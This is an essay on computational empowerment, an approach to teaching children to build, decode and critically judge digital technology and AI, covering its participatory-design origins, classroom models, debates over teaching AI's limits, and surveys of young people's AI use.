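# Computational empowerment: teaching young people to question the limits and social effects of AI

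## What computational empowerment means and where it came from

Computational empowerment is an approach to teaching children about digital technology. Its supporters want children not only to use and program technology, but also to understand it, judge how it affects their lives and society, and help shape it. The idea comes from child-computer interaction, the research field that studies and designs technology with and for children. Iversen, Smith and Dindler, three researchers based in Denmark, named the approach in *From computational thinking to computational empowerment* (2018) and proposed it as an answer to the growing demand for digital literacy in schools. They built on FabLab@School, a Danish project that brought digital fabrication (3D printers, laser cutters, small programmable circuits) into schools and surveyed pupils about technology.

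The term "computational empowerment" deliberately adapts an older one, "computational thinking", which means framing a problem so that a computer can carry out the solution. The computer scientist Jeannette Wing popularized the older term in a 2006 essay, and computational thinking became the usual aim of school programming. A pupil who has learned it can break a task into parts and write steps for a machine to follow, for instance to sort a list of songs. She need not ask why anyone wants the songs sorted or how the order affects the musicians at the bottom of the list. Iversen and colleagues extended computational thinking to cover such questions.

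### From trade unions to classrooms

The political side of the approach comes from participatory design, a Scandinavian tradition in which people affected by a technology help design it. The tradition began with trade unions. In the early 1970s Norwegian employers were bringing in computer systems to plan and control production, and workers knew too little about the systems to challenge them. The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union started a project with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard. At first the researchers expected to write reports for the union, but partway through they decided to count as results the actions that union members took based on what they had learned. Groups of workers studied the systems in their own plants, using teaching material from the project, and drew up demands. By the mid-1970s Norwegian unions had won agreements that gave workers a right to information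 about new computer systems and let them elect representatives to deal with such systems.

So the workers learned about computers in order to bargain over them, and they bargained as a group. Later Scandinavian projects focused more on design. In the 1980s, for example, typographers and researchers used mock-ups to try out page-layout systems together before the software for them existed.

Research with children adopted the methods of participatory design more readily than its politics. A well-known example is Cooperative Inquiry, which grew out of the work of the American researcher Allison Druin. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) explains that it treats children as experts in being children and as equal partners with adult researchers in designing new technology. This approach now extends to AI. Children have contributed concepts for future AI systems and helped design social robots, according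 to the survey of earlier work in *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026).

Much of this research mainly produces better technology, or better knowledge of what children want from it. Computational empowerment instead emphasizes what the child can do afterwards. Iversen, Smith and Dindler laid the groundwork in 2017, when they argued for treating the child as a "protagonist", someone who drives the development of a technology and also reflects on its consequences.

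### The definition, and the idea of Bildung

Iversen and colleagues define computational empowerment as a process in which children, individually and in groups, gain the skills, insight and reflexivity to understand digital technology and its effects, and to take part in making and criticising it. Reflexivity here means the habit of examining one's own part in something. Under this definition, children should be able to create technology, understand its role in society, and judge its role in their own lives, which may include deciding to use less of it.

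An ordinary programming course covers the ability to create. The other two abilities owe a good deal to the idea of Bildung (*dannelse* in Danish), a German word with no close English equivalent. It means educating a person to think independently and live responsibly with others, rather than training them for a job. The German educationist Wolfgang Klafki, whose work has strongly influenced Danish teacher training, described its aims as self-determination, a share in common decisions, and solidarity with people who have neither. On this view, a pupil who will never write software still needs to understand it, much as a pupil who will never stand for parliament needs to understand elections.

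The proposal also had economic aims from the start. Its stated purpose was to connect the political tradition of participatory design with plans for both a digital labour market and a digital society. That made it easier to offer to education ministries, but left open which aim should take priority when lesson time is short.

### Six steps, forwards and backwards

In the classroom, the approach is a design process with six steps: brief, field study, ideation, fabrication, argumentation and reflection. Pupils can follow the steps forwards to build their own intentions into a technology. The researchers call this "coding", a term that here covers more than writing program code. Pupils can also follow the steps backwards from a finished product to work out which intentions other people have built into it, which the researchers call "decoding".

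Datafy, a teaching tool still in development, shows both directions. Pupils use it to build a small system that recommends music. Karl-Emil Bilstrup, Luke Connelly and Maja Dybboe describe the tool in a collection by Sharma, Iivari and colleagues (2026), *Special issue on Pushing the Boundaries of Computational Empowerment of Children*. Datafy's makers do not divide the pupils' work into the six steps, but the steps fit it well.

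The brief sets the problem, such as choosing music for a school party. In the field study, pupils find out about the people concerned, here by collecting data on their own and their classmates' favourite songs. In ideation, they come up with possible solutions and compare them, such as playing the songs that most people named or giving each group of friends a turn. In fabrication, they build the system, filtering the data and studying charts of it until they have a rule for recommending songs. They then present the system to others and defend it in the argumentation stage, perhaps to a pupil whose favourite song never comes up. In reflection, they look back at what they assumed about their classmates and what they would now do differently. Bilstrup and his co-authors report that pupils are often frustrated by recommendations they did not want, and that this shows them how much such a system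 depends on its data.

Then the class turns to a commercial streaming app and works through the stages in reverse. Pupils start with reflection, because a finished product reaches people through its effects on their lives, and ask whether the app has changed what they listen to or for how long. At argumentation they question the company's case for its product, such as the claim that a playlist is "made for you". At fabrication they ask what data and calculations the app runs on. At ideation they look for designs the company could have chosen but didn't, such as a playlist of local musicians. At the field study they ask whose listening the designers studied, and at the brief they ask what problem the company set out to solve. A brief to help people find music can lead to a different app than a brief to keep subscribers from leaving. The answers get less certain the further back pupils go,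 because they can observe the effects directly but have to infer the brief, which companies usually keep private.

Some young people have done part of this analysis on the "danceability" score that Spotify has given songs. The streaming service describes the score as a combination of tempo, rhythm stability, beat strength and regularity. In a 2022 American study by Lee and colleagues, 16 participants aged 15 to 19 learned how the score worked and questioned its authority, then went from decoding back to coding by building a rating system that better reflected their views. *Agency in Child–AI Interaction* (Voysey, Vizgirda and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as an example of how understanding a system lets children act on it.

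In 2020 the three researchers developed their proposal into a model for lower secondary schools. They had earlier written about pupils' creative and critical engagement with technology, and now explicitly added analytical engagement. They also showed how the idea appeared in the curriculum for technology comprehension, a subject Denmark was then trialling. The subject had four areas: digital empowerment, digital design and design processes, computational thinking, and the practical ability to act with technology. The last two have counterparts in other countries' curricula, while combining digital design with digital empowerment was a Danish development.

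Danish education researchers soon objected to how the new subject treated analysis. Its curriculum had pupils examine a technology's purpose and the intentions behind it. The critics argued that this focuses on how the technology came about and never reaches its consequences for society. Their criticism is fair, because a technology can have effects that no designer intended. If musicians start to write shorter introductions because listeners skip long ones, a pupil who looks only for intentions will miss the change.

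Teachers also needed more help with analysis than a reversed design process gave them. *DORIT* (Dindler, Iversen and colleagues, 2023) offered a separate model for analysis, whose name stands for "Do your Own Research In Technology". Eighteen teachers helped to design and test lesson plans using the model for grades 1, 6, 7 and 9. As a proof of concept, the plans show that teachers can turn the model into lessons, even for children in their first year of school, but they don't show what the children learn.

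### What machine learning changes

Decoding a streaming app is also technically difficult. In a conventional program, somebody wrote every rule, so a pupil who finds one can ask why it is there. But recommendation systems and chatbots come largely from machine learning, in which builders fit a system to examples instead of writing its rules by hand.

Suppose that a class wants a program to decide whether a song is good for dancing. The pupils collect 200 songs and describe each by three numbers, for tempo, loudness and regularity of beat. Then they listen to every song and give it a label, "danceable" or "not danceable". The program they are making is a classifier, a machine-learning system that sorts inputs into categories. A very simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

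score = (w₁ × tempo) + (w₂ × loudness) + (w₃ × regularity)

If the score passes a fixed threshold, the answer is "danceable". At the start, the weights are arbitrary and the answers are poor. During training, the model goes through the labelled songs, compares each answer with the pupils' label, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the answers mostly match the labels. The final weights are set by training rather than chosen by a person, but they depend on the songs, the three measurements and the labels that people chose.

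Before training, the pupils set aside 40 of the songs for testing. The other 160 are the training data, the examples used to adjust the system's weights. The pupils test on separate songs because good answers on the training songs would be little evidence that the system can handle new ones.

Now suppose that 190 of the 200 songs are pop with a steady drum beat and ten are waltzes, which the pupils have correctly labelled as danceable. The test has the same proportions, with 38 pop songs and two waltzes. Training fits the weights almost entirely to pop, so the classifier might get all 38 pop songs right and both waltzes wrong. It would still score 95%, and the class could be well pleased with it. The pupils would get little warning from the test, because its songs come from the same lopsided collection as the training songs. More rounds of training would not add the missing waltzes.

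The labels can also cause problems. If only the techno fans in the class did the labelling, the system's output would reflect their taste but look like a fact about music. Both faults are examples of bias, a systematic skew in a system's output that often affects some groups more than others. Commercial systems have the same weaknesses, though they have far more weights. Pupils encounter these weaknesses first-hand with ML-machine, another tool that Bilstrup, Connelly and Dybboe describe in the collection by Sharma and colleagues. The pupils use it to train small systems on data from their own movements, and unintended biases get into their datasets.

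*Participatory AI* (2025), an account of how participatory design applies to AI systems, points out that the design of these systems is never finished, because data shape them and they keep changing in use. A pupil who asks only what the designers intended will therefore miss much of what determines the output. To decode a system, she also has to ask where the examples in its data came from, who labelled them, and who is missing from them.

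A classifier picks its answer from a fixed list of categories, and a tester can usually mark that answer right or wrong. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, generates new text by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next, so its answers don't come from a fixed list, and a question often has no single correct answer.

Language models depend on their training data just as classifiers do, and this is easy to see in a small one. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Promoting young people's agency in the age of AI* describes Finnish school projects in which pupils train what their teachers call "baby LLMs" (LLM is short for large language model), first on *Alice in Wonderland* and then on other books. A model trained only on *Alice* has plenty of material on rabbits and queens but none on telephones.

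### From understanding to action

A pupil may understand all this and still change nothing. Participatory design researchers had made a similar criticism of their own field, that it paid too little attention to whether people had more say after a project ended. Netta Iivari of the University of Oulu in Finland was already arguing for a larger role for children in *Empowering children to make and shape our digital futures* (2020). In 2024, she and her colleagues called this role "transformative agency".

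Iivari et al. (2024), in *Transformative agency*, define it as children's ability to actively change their own affairs, those they share with others, or those of society, to make society better and more just. With the music app, a pupil might change her own affairs by switching off automatic recommendations. A class might change a shared affair by agreeing on how to choose the music for its parties. Pupils might try to change society by campaigning for streaming services to explain their recommendations to children.

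The definition rests on cultural-historical activity theory, which goes back to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Its unit of study is shared activity, in which people pursue a common purpose with certain tools and under certain rules. Change tends to start where these conflict, as when a school bans phones and then sets homework that needs one. *Agency in cultural-historical activity theory* compares three of the theory's accounts of how people get from such a conflict to action. Anna Stetsenko stresses that people become who they are by committing themselves to changing the world. Annalisa Sannino argues that people stuck between conflicting motives start to act by using an outside aid, such as a plan or a tool. Anne Edwards looks at how people draw on one another's expertise.

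In Iivari's school projects, for example, pupils begin by imagining that a stone in their pocket is a magic tool and spend a week noticing which problems they would like it to solve, according to the Raspberry Pi Foundation. They try out various technologies, then work in groups on a design that uses AI to address a problem they choose, such as bullying or racism. They make an advertisement for their design and an "anti-advert" about the harm it might do. Some go on to prepare campaign material for the rest of the school. The full sequence can take ten weeks or more.

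It is harder to say when a child has shown transformative agency. The definition by Iivari et al. requires the change to make society better and more just, so somebody has to judge whether it does. Other researchers don't require this. One study in a table of definitions compiled by Voysey and colleagues defines transformative agency as the initiative and commitment to transform the setting of one's activity for personal, academic, working or civic ends. Pupils who organised to get a classmate's music banned from the party might qualify under this definition, but probably not under the one by Iivari et al.

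Voysey and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of children's agency with AI, and 16 gave no explicit definition of agency, autonomy or empowerment. Only one set out in advance what would count as a sign of agency and then looked for it. The review covers a single database and leaves out some work on children as designers, so these counts do not describe the whole literature on computational empowerment. They are still a reason for caution when a study reports that children "showed agency". The term "agency" is also used broadly. Kaup, Fredskilde and Møller's *Children's Transformative Agency in Computational Play* applies it to Danish kindergarten children who improvise and rearrange the tasks in games played without computers.

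### The manifesto of May 2026

In May 2026, nine researchers from six countries, including Iversen, Iivari and the American learning scientist Yasmin Kafai, published the most ambitious version of the idea as a manifesto. The manifesto grew out of a workshop in Reykjavik the year before and opens the collection by Sharma and colleagues.

The nine make six commitments. They will treat children as co-creators of technology and agents of change, and encourage both curiosity about technology and reflection on its limits and social consequences. They promise to foster care for other people and the planet, help children from across the world imagine inclusive futures, and cultivate hope, by which they mean a motive for collective action and a way to overcome fear and resignation. The last and most practical commitment is to build lasting support in schools through teacher education, competence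 frameworks and education policy. AI does not appear by name in any of the six, which concern digital technology in general.

The manifesto states values but gives teachers no way to tell whether a class has met them. It describes children as "inherently capable" of bringing about change, but elsewhere says adults must create opportunities for them to develop the knowledge, skills and language to take part in decisions. Voysey and colleagues found the same division across the studies they reviewed, some of which treat agency as something children already have and may lose, and others as something that grows with help. The second view requires years of teaching from a school, while the first mainly requires it not to get in children's way.

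Unlike schoolchildren, the Norwegian metalworkers also had a union that could take their demands to an employer and get a signed agreement. Bilstrup, Connelly and Dybboe raise a similar problem in the same collection. They argue that much political engagement today achieves little that lasts, partly because it lacks the support of institutions, and they ask whether the need is for more critical individuals or for stronger communities through which to act.

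## The arguments for teaching AI's limits and harms alongside its use

Teaching a class about bias leaves less time for learning to use AI well, so supporters of computational empowerment need good reasons to do it. They argue that people need knowledge to have a say in the systems used to judge them, that people tend to trust AI too much, and that technical skill alone doesn't give them judgement.

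### The democratic argument

Schools, employers and online platforms now use software to make decisions about young people. In *Young people are being judged by algorithms*, Karim (2026) argues that every pupil should learn how such decisions are made, where they go wrong and what they can do in response. The Fulcrum's *We’re teaching kids to use AI for jobs* (2026) makes a similar case for American schools and treats questioning AI as both a civic and a career skill.

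Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Automated systems make or influence decisions that matter in people's lives.
2. In a democracy, people should have a say in the power that others hold over them.
3. People can't use that say well unless they know roughly how the systems work and where they fail.
4. School is the best place to teach this, because it reaches nearly everyone.

Few people would dispute the first two steps, but the third is weaker than it looks. Citizens have a say over nuclear power and new medicines, though hardly any of them could explain how a reactor or a drug trial works. They rely on regulators, journalists and campaign groups to understand these things for them, and they could do the same with AI.

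Events in England in 2020 give some support to this doubt. The pandemic had stopped that summer's A-levels, the exams that decide university places, so the exam regulator used a statistical model to set the grades, partly from each school's past results. The model lowered almost 40% of the grades that teachers had submitted. Pupils protested in the streets, and within days the government went back to the teachers' grades. The protesters could object without having taken a course on algorithms because they knew roughly what grades to expect, and the whole year group got its results on the same morning and could compare them.

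Suppose instead that a screening program turns down a 17-year-old for a Saturday job. She never sees the other applicants, and she may not know that the employer used software at all. The third step is much stronger here, because people don't protest against decisions they can't see. She needs to know that such programs exist, that they can work worse for some groups than for others, and how to ask for an explanation or for a person to review the decision, but she doesn't need to know how to train a classifier. So the democratic argument supports teaching some technical ideas and a good deal about rights and complaints, which a course on machine learning could easily leave out.

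Some supporters promise more than this. In *Teaching Machine Learning in K–12 Computing Education*, Tedre, Toivonen and colleagues (2021) review 63 publications on machine learning in schools and suggest that, with suitable teaching, learning its principles can be an antidote to malicious data collection, attempts to sway elections and targeted advertising. That claim is too strong, because companies can still profile pupils who understand how profiling works. The review maps a young field without grading the quality of the research, so it can't show that such teaching protects pupils. The researchers are more convincing when they say that ordinary programming lessons don't equip pupils to ask about profiling and prediction.

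The fourth step has a gap too. Automated systems already judge adults, and adults have the votes.

### Overtrust, and the danger of replacing it with distrust

The argument from overtrust, which means relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants, is that pupils believe AI too readily and so accept its mistakes, and that watching it fail will make them more careful. Surveys and experiments are needed to establish how much pupils overtrust AI, but schools are already acting on the argument. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy*, an Associated Press report by Gecker and Bynum (2026), describes a course in Charleston, South Carolina, that shows pupils what can happen when someone asks a chatbot to help with a research paper, including the chatbot confidently citing studies that don't exist. The course tells pupils always to verify factual information.

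The argument also depends on pupils directing their extra care at the wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 95 out of 100 homework questions right. A pupil who believes every answer ends up with 95 true beliefs and five false ones. If a lesson on AI's failures makes her so wary that she rejects one answer in five, more or less at random, then on average she rejects 19 true answers and one false one, and knows less than if she had believed them all. The more accurate the chatbot is, the more true answers and the fewer false ones she rejects this way.

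Bilstrup, Connelly and Dybboe raise the same danger in the collection by Sharma and colleagues. They write that unreflective criticism of misinformation on social media does more harm than good, because people who hear that it is a big problem start to distrust information in general. As evidence they cite van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023), in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, who ran an experiment with 1,305 American adults. Each participant read one of five things:

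- an article containing misinformation
- the same article followed by a fact-check
- a warning that misinformation is everywhere
- a notice saying that misinformation can do damage but is fairly rare
- an article about the restoration of a painting, for comparison

Everyone then rated the credibility of four true news items on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had read the general warning and people who had read only the misinformation both rated the items as less credible than the comparison group did. Neither the fact-check nor the notice made a significant difference, although people who had read the notice gave the items higher ratings than people who had read the warning.

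The experiment supports a narrower claim than the one Bilstrup and his co-authors make. It tested a warning and didn't test criticism of any kind. The participants were 47 years old on average, had to spend only half a minute on the text, and rated news without seeing which outlet it came from. They saw no false headlines, so the results can't show whether the warning also helped people reject falsehoods, which might have made the loss worthwhile.

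A larger set of experiments did include false claims. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong either fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. In the United States, most of these made people less likely to believe false claims, but most also made them less likely to believe true ones. Only the fact-checks in the United States clearly made people better at telling true claims from false ones. In Poland, one type of news coverage made people worse at this, and in Hong Kong nothing had a significant effect. When the researchers retested the American participants a week later, all the effects had gone.

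Of the interventions in these experiments, the tips most resemble a lesson, and their results are mixed. Ordinary tips for spotting fake news didn't significantly raise doubt about true claims in either the United States or Poland. Tips for spotting biased news, which the researchers designed to avoid that side effect, raised doubt about true claims in both countries, though the two sets of tips didn't differ significantly. Wording seems to matter in other settings too. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* reports that a warning banner about the reputation of sources lowered trust in accurate search results, while Google's own banner, which says that results are changing quickly, had no effect.

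None of these studies tested children or chatbots, and a course lasts longer than a banner and lets pupils practise. Still, the studies give teachers a reason to prefer specific examples to general warnings. Showing a class one invented reference, and how to look it up in a library catalogue, is close to a fact-check. A Utah education official suggested to Gecker and Bynum a line for talking with younger children, "A robot can lie", which is closer to a general warning. It may be a fine way to start a conversation, but a child who hears nothing else has no way to tell when the robot is right.

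### Skill without judgement

The third argument is that technical skill doesn't produce judgement by itself, so schools need to do more than teach programming and machine learning well. A pupil could train an accurate system to spot lonely classmates without ever asking whether anyone should build one.

Tedre and colleagues point out that students can now train and apply machine-learning models while knowing little about how they work. Modern tools therefore make it easier for a pupil to become skilled at building working systems without learning what would make one fail, let alone whom it might hurt.

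Annemiek Veldhuis, Sadhbh Kenny and Alissa Antle, who study design and technology education in Canada, report something similar in their paper in the same collection. In their own projects, they say, pupils did not reflect critically on their own while making things, and teachers had to prompt them with tools and questions throughout. Pupils who had set out to design for a value such as fairness often dropped it for a design that seemed to work better. The researchers favour critical teaching and did not compare classes with and without the prompts, but their observations cast doubt on the idea that judgement simply comes with practice.

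The argument does not show that pupils can judge technology well without technical skill. Bilstrup and his co-authors say that pupils reflect better on what technology does when they have worked with it themselves. The pupil with the loneliness detector will ask sharper questions about it if she knows that somebody had to decide which classmates counted as lonely in the training data.

### The case for putting use and job skills first

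School time is limited, and there is a serious case for teaching pupils to use AI first. Pupils already use it, and student focus groups in Charleston told the school district that everyone did and that nobody had shown them how. Pupils without well-informed parents depend on school for the good habits that others pick up at home. If employers come to expect fluency with AI, a school that spends its one free hour a week on the politics of algorithms may leave its poorest pupils at a disadvantage in the job market.

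Using AI is also easier to teach than questioning it. In the collection by Sharma and colleagues, Petra Weixelbraun and Barbara Göbl of the University of Vienna, who support computational empowerment, admit that short lessons, limited training and a lack of resources hinder it. A teacher with one afternoon of training can probably show a class how to get useful feedback on an essay. Leading a good discussion about power and accountability is harder, and a bad discussion can be worse than none. People also seldom judge a tool well before they have used it. On this view, pupils should learn to use AI competently before they learn to criticise it.

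One weakness of this case is that job skills go out of date. Tedre and colleagues trace how computing experts kept changing their minds about what a beginner had to know. In the 1950s it was electronics, later machine code, and then assembly language, and each time the tools changed. A pupil who starts secondary school today will enter work in five to ten years, and nobody knows whether skill at writing prompts will still matter then. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already offer schools training in their own products, so lessons in using AI have well-funded backers, but no company has the same interest in teaching pupils when not to use its product.

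Competent use also includes knowing what can go wrong. Kristina Yamada, the Utah official who spoke of lying robots, tells older pupils that they may let ChatGPT write code but must be able to fix the program when it stops working. Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Gecker and Bynum that good AI literacy includes knowing when not to use it. An employer would agree with both, so a sensible job-skills course would cover AI's limits anyway, at least those that cause trouble for the user.

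A course justified only by the job market would have less reason to cover harm to other people. A personnel manager can be an expert user of software that unfairly rejects applicants and may never notice a problem, because the people it rejects don't work for her. Anyone who wants schools to teach about those applicants has to rely on the democratic argument or on fairness.

### Critique or trade-offs?

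Supporters of computational empowerment also disagree about how to teach AI's harms. Veldhuis, Kenny and Antle want more room for critique and refusal, while Bilstrup, Connelly and Dybboe want pupils to work through practical dilemmas. Both groups wrote position papers for the workshop that led to the May 2026 collection, and neither responds to the other by name.

Veldhuis and her co-authors start from constructionism, the theory that people learn well by building things that matter to them. They use it in their own teaching, but they worry that such projects drift into technosolutionism, the habit of treating social problems as if technology could solve them. For example, if a teacher asks a class to design something that helps lonely pupils, every group may make an app, because a group that proposed longer lunch breaks would have nothing to show on a screen.

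To resist the drift, they separate critical thinking from critique. Critical thinking, as they use the term, means reasoning well about evidence and assumptions to reach a sound judgement within a given situation. Critique means questioning the situation itself by asking whose values a system carries, who gains from it and who loses. With the loneliness app, a critical thinker checks how often it mistakes a quiet pupil for a lonely one, while a critic asks why the school wants a list of lonely pupils. A class can be very good at critical thinking and never get to critique. They draw a similar line between reflection, in which pupils look back at what went well, and critical reflection, in which pupils ask how institutions and power shaped their experience.

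To teach critique, they borrow from critical literacy, a tradition that taught pupils to look for the interests behind a text. The American education researchers Mitzi Lewison, Amy Seely Flint and Katie Van Sluys described four dimensions of it in 2002, and the loneliness app can illustrate all four.

| Dimension | What pupils might do with the loneliness app |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the commonplace | Ask why it has come to seem normal to look for feelings in data |
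| Considering multiple viewpoints | Describe the app as a lonely pupil, a wrongly flagged pupil and an overworked counsellor would see it |
| Focusing on the sociopolitical | Find out who sells such software, who would see the list, and whether the school has cut its counselling |
| Taking action | Bring a proposal to the school council, with or without an app in it |

The boldest proposal from Veldhuis and her co-authors is a new role for children, the "design rebel". Earlier researchers had cast children as users, testers, design partners or protagonists. The rebel may refuse the task, subvert it, mock it or deliberately misuse the technology. One rebel might decline to build the loneliness app and explain why. Another might build a version that announces the names of lonely pupils over the school loudspeaker, to make the privacy problem obvious. Veldhuis and her co-authors noticed that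 pupils were already producing absurd or hostile designs as criticism, and that hardly anyone treated these as serious proposals.

The design rebel will be awkward for schools because rebellion is an odd thing for a teacher to assign and grade. Teachers also need a way to tell a principled refusal from a wish to avoid work. Asking for reasons would help, since classmates can ask the same questions about a refusal as about a finished design. Veldhuis, Kenny and Antle report other difficulties from their projects. Pressure to agree weakened the values that pupils had chosen. Pupils found it hard to imagine anything beyond what seemed feasible, and they needed steady help to talk about power. The researchers also say it is unclear whether imagining alternatives makes pupils more able to act. The design rebel is still only an idea, and there is no evidence yet that it benefits pupils.

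Bilstrup and his co-authors worry that classes often discuss technology through broad principles that are easy to agree on, such as the United Nations' goals for sustainable development. It is easy to support both privacy and helping lonely people, but a general discussion never reaches the hard cases where one gets in the way of the other. They also found in their own teaching that lessons on the dangers of sharing data could leave pupils feeling powerless. These lessons treated the pupils' favourite apps as simply bad and did not cover why pupils enjoyed them.

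So they propose what they call a pragmatic approach, in which pupils work with real technology, run into its limits and have to make choices. The loneliness app is one of their examples. Pupils have to work out whether they can build a system that helps lonely classmates without collecting personal data that might expose them. A class might try an app that lists lunch tables with free seats and records nothing about who looks at it. This protects privacy but doesn't help a pupil who is too shy to open the app. A version that searches messages for signs of loneliness might find her, but it would also read everyone's messages. Another of their examples is a model that predicts how people vote, which a party could use to understand voters or to manipulate them. Their teaching tools, including ML-machine and the text-generation exercises of the Engine Room, are meant to make such choices explicit.

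The two groups agree on more than their language suggests. Both want pupils to make things and to ask who benefits, but they disagree about whether deciding not to build is a real option. A lesson in which pupils compare designs favours building one of them, and critique can correct that bias. But if the class rejects every app, the lonely pupils are still lonely. A pupil who rejects the apps without considering those pupils has avoided the hard part, as has one who only recites principles. A teacher could ask each group to compare its app with a non-technical remedy and with doing nothing, and to say who would be worse off under each. This exercise combines both approaches, though nobody has shown that it teaches more than either alone.

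### Two objections to the whole project

Some critics think teaching children about AI's harms puts the burden on the wrong people. The Charleston course warns pupils not to share personal information with AI tools, because companies may store it, train on it or leak it. The advice is sensible, but companies could collect less data, and lawmakers could require them to. A pupil who has taken the course may also blame herself if her data leaks.

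Utah has handled the same risk differently. Gecker and Bynum report that Matt Winters, the state's AI education specialist, negotiated data privacy agreements with suppliers on behalf of its schools. Such an agreement can protect even pupils who learned nothing from a privacy lesson. When a rule or contract can remove a danger with little effort, it is a better safeguard than a lesson.

The objection is especially strong against the claim that children will shape technology themselves. In an opinion paper in *Research in Child–Computer Interaction*, written after asking 25 colleagues for their views, Antle and Hourcade (2022) question how much their own field has done for children outside the laboratory. They write that research prototypes very rarely grow into better products for children, although many of their colleagues assume that they will. One reason is that it is often unclear who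 would pay, and another is that researchers lack the time and training to bring a product to market. If Antle and Hourcade are right, calling children "co-creators" of technology may make them partly responsible for it while giving them very little control over it.

Supporters can reply that rules depend on people who want them, notice when a company breaks them and complain. The Norwegian metalworkers, for example, won their agreements after studying the machines. This argument supports lessons that teach pupils what companies and schools owe them, but not lessons that consist only of precautions.

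Other critics object that empowerment depends on the situation, so no lesson can empower pupils in general. A pupil may know what is wrong with her school's homework platform and still have to use it to pass. Equipment, family and culture also matter. In the collection by Sharma and colleagues, Spruha Satavlekar, Sridhar Iyer and Shitanshu Mishra write about Indian children who mainly go online by phone, and call for an "everyday" version of computational empowerment that asks less of pupils and schools. In the same collection, Torkil Clemmensen and Zhao Yubing write that Chinese children are more likely than Western children to follow the opinions of parents and teachers. If so, an exercise in open dissent that feels liberating to pupils in Copenhagen might seem rude to pupils in Shanghai.

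Teaching should fit the place where it happens, but course designers can use this as an excuse. If they blame the situation whenever a course fails, no result can count against their design. They can avoid this by saying beforehand what pupils should be able to do after the course, and where. One modest aim that anyone could check is that pupils can challenge a wrong decision by the school's attendance software.

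### Which limits will last?

AI's limits keep changing, whatever schools decide to teach about them. In the summer of 2026, Amanda Bickerstaff, who runs the training organization AI for Education, prompted an AI tool to "create a map of the world" in front of an auditorium of teachers and principals in Charleston. The audience gasped and laughed at the result, which labeled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya just "Africa". Dozens of other names were misspelled or gibberish. Gecker and Bynum report that Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration to anyone who wants children not to overtrust these tools.

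This demonstration is memorable but will date quickly. Garbled lettering was typical of early image generators, which drew words as shapes without reliably spelling them, and newer ones spell far better. A chatbot that can run code can also draw the map from a public file of borders and place names, in which case the spelling is as accurate as the file. A pupil who tries the prompt at home on a better tool may get a perfectly labelled map. She could decide that her teacher was out of date, or that AI used to make mistakes and has stopped, and neither conclusion will make her more careful.

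Even if an AI-generated map spells every label correctly, it still has to show Western Sahara either as part of Morocco, which controls most of it, or as a separate territory, as the United Nations lists it. If the map uses the familiar Mercator projection, Greenland will look about as big as Africa, which is actually 14 times larger. These choices reflect somebody's values or habit. Pupils can also ask whose maps the company used as training data and whether it paid for them. And if a publisher prints the map in a textbook with a border in the wrong place, somebody has to answer for the error, whether that is the AI company, the publisher or the teacher who ordered the book.

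Invented references are a harder case, because better models make them rarer but not harmless. If a chatbot invents one reference in ten, a pupil who checks ten has about a two-in-three chance of catching at least one, and she learns to keep checking. If it invents one in 500, she can check 50 and about nine times out of ten find nothing wrong. She will probably, and reasonably, stop checking. Then an invented reference turns up in an essay, or years later in a legal brief. With good models, it is no longer very useful to teach pupils only that "AI makes things up". They need practice in deciding which answers to check, based on how much harm a mistake would do as well as how likely it is.

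The same problem affects the advice of Bilstrup, Connelly and Dybboe, drawn from a 2022 essay, to concentrate on today's "powerful-but-flawed technology" and leave aside the prospect of a perfect, general-purpose AI. A course that took its list of flaws from 2022 would now be mostly out of date, and the more general systems that seemed speculative then are much closer.

Pupils can keep using a method for finding limits themselves. Nobody can check a machine-learning model by reading the millions of numbers inside it. As Tedre and colleagues note, people have to test it to establish statistically how well it works. A class can do that with any model, however new. It could repeat the map prompt every September and record which mistakes have gone. The misspelled country names may soon disappear, but the class will still have to argue about how a map should show Western Sahara.

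## Surveys and observation: what young people believe about AI before teaching

If pupils already doubt AI about as much as they should, lessons on its mistakes will do little good and might make them too wary. Several large surveys from 2025 and 2026 asked young people about AI, and a few researchers have watched children use it. The surveys are good evidence of how many young people use AI and what they expect from it, but much weaker evidence of whether they trust it too much, because none tested whether children accept wrong answers.

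### How much young people use AI

In September and October 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% used chatbots. Of all those surveyed, 57% had used one to search for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork, and 12% for emotional support or advice. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. This was most common among poorer teenagers, at 20% in households with incomes under $30,000 a year compared with 7% in those with $75,000 or more.

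Younger children use AI too. In a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that advises families on technology, 86% used AI and 24% used it every day. The survey defined AI broadly, including the summaries above search engine results, which 75% of the children had used. The organization also summarizes a separate survey of 1,211 children in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). More than a third of the nine-year-olds in that survey had used a chatbot or AI companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

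Only 11% of the teenagers who had used AI, and 15% of the younger users, said they enjoyed it "a lot". The others may see it simply as a tool, like a word processor, or feel uneasy about using it.

### Do they trust it too much?

The most direct evidence on trust comes from Common Sense Media's March survey, which asked children to judge the statement that AI can tell true things from false ones. In response, 42% thought it was true, 23% didn't know, and 35% called it false, which the organization counted as the right answer. Only 10% were sure it was false. Children who said they knew "a lot" about how AI works did barely better, at 37%. Boys were more likely than girls to say they knew a lot (25% against 15%), but no more likely to give the right answers.

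Common Sense Media concludes from answers like these that many children trust that AI is always right. That goes too far, because the statement doesn't include the word "always". Chatbots can often tell a true claim from a false one, and they have become better at it. A child who has watched a chatbot find mistakes in her maths homework has good reason to answer "true", even if she knows it sometimes gets things wrong. The self-declared experts' poor results could mean that their confidence is misplaced or that the statement is a bad test of knowledge.

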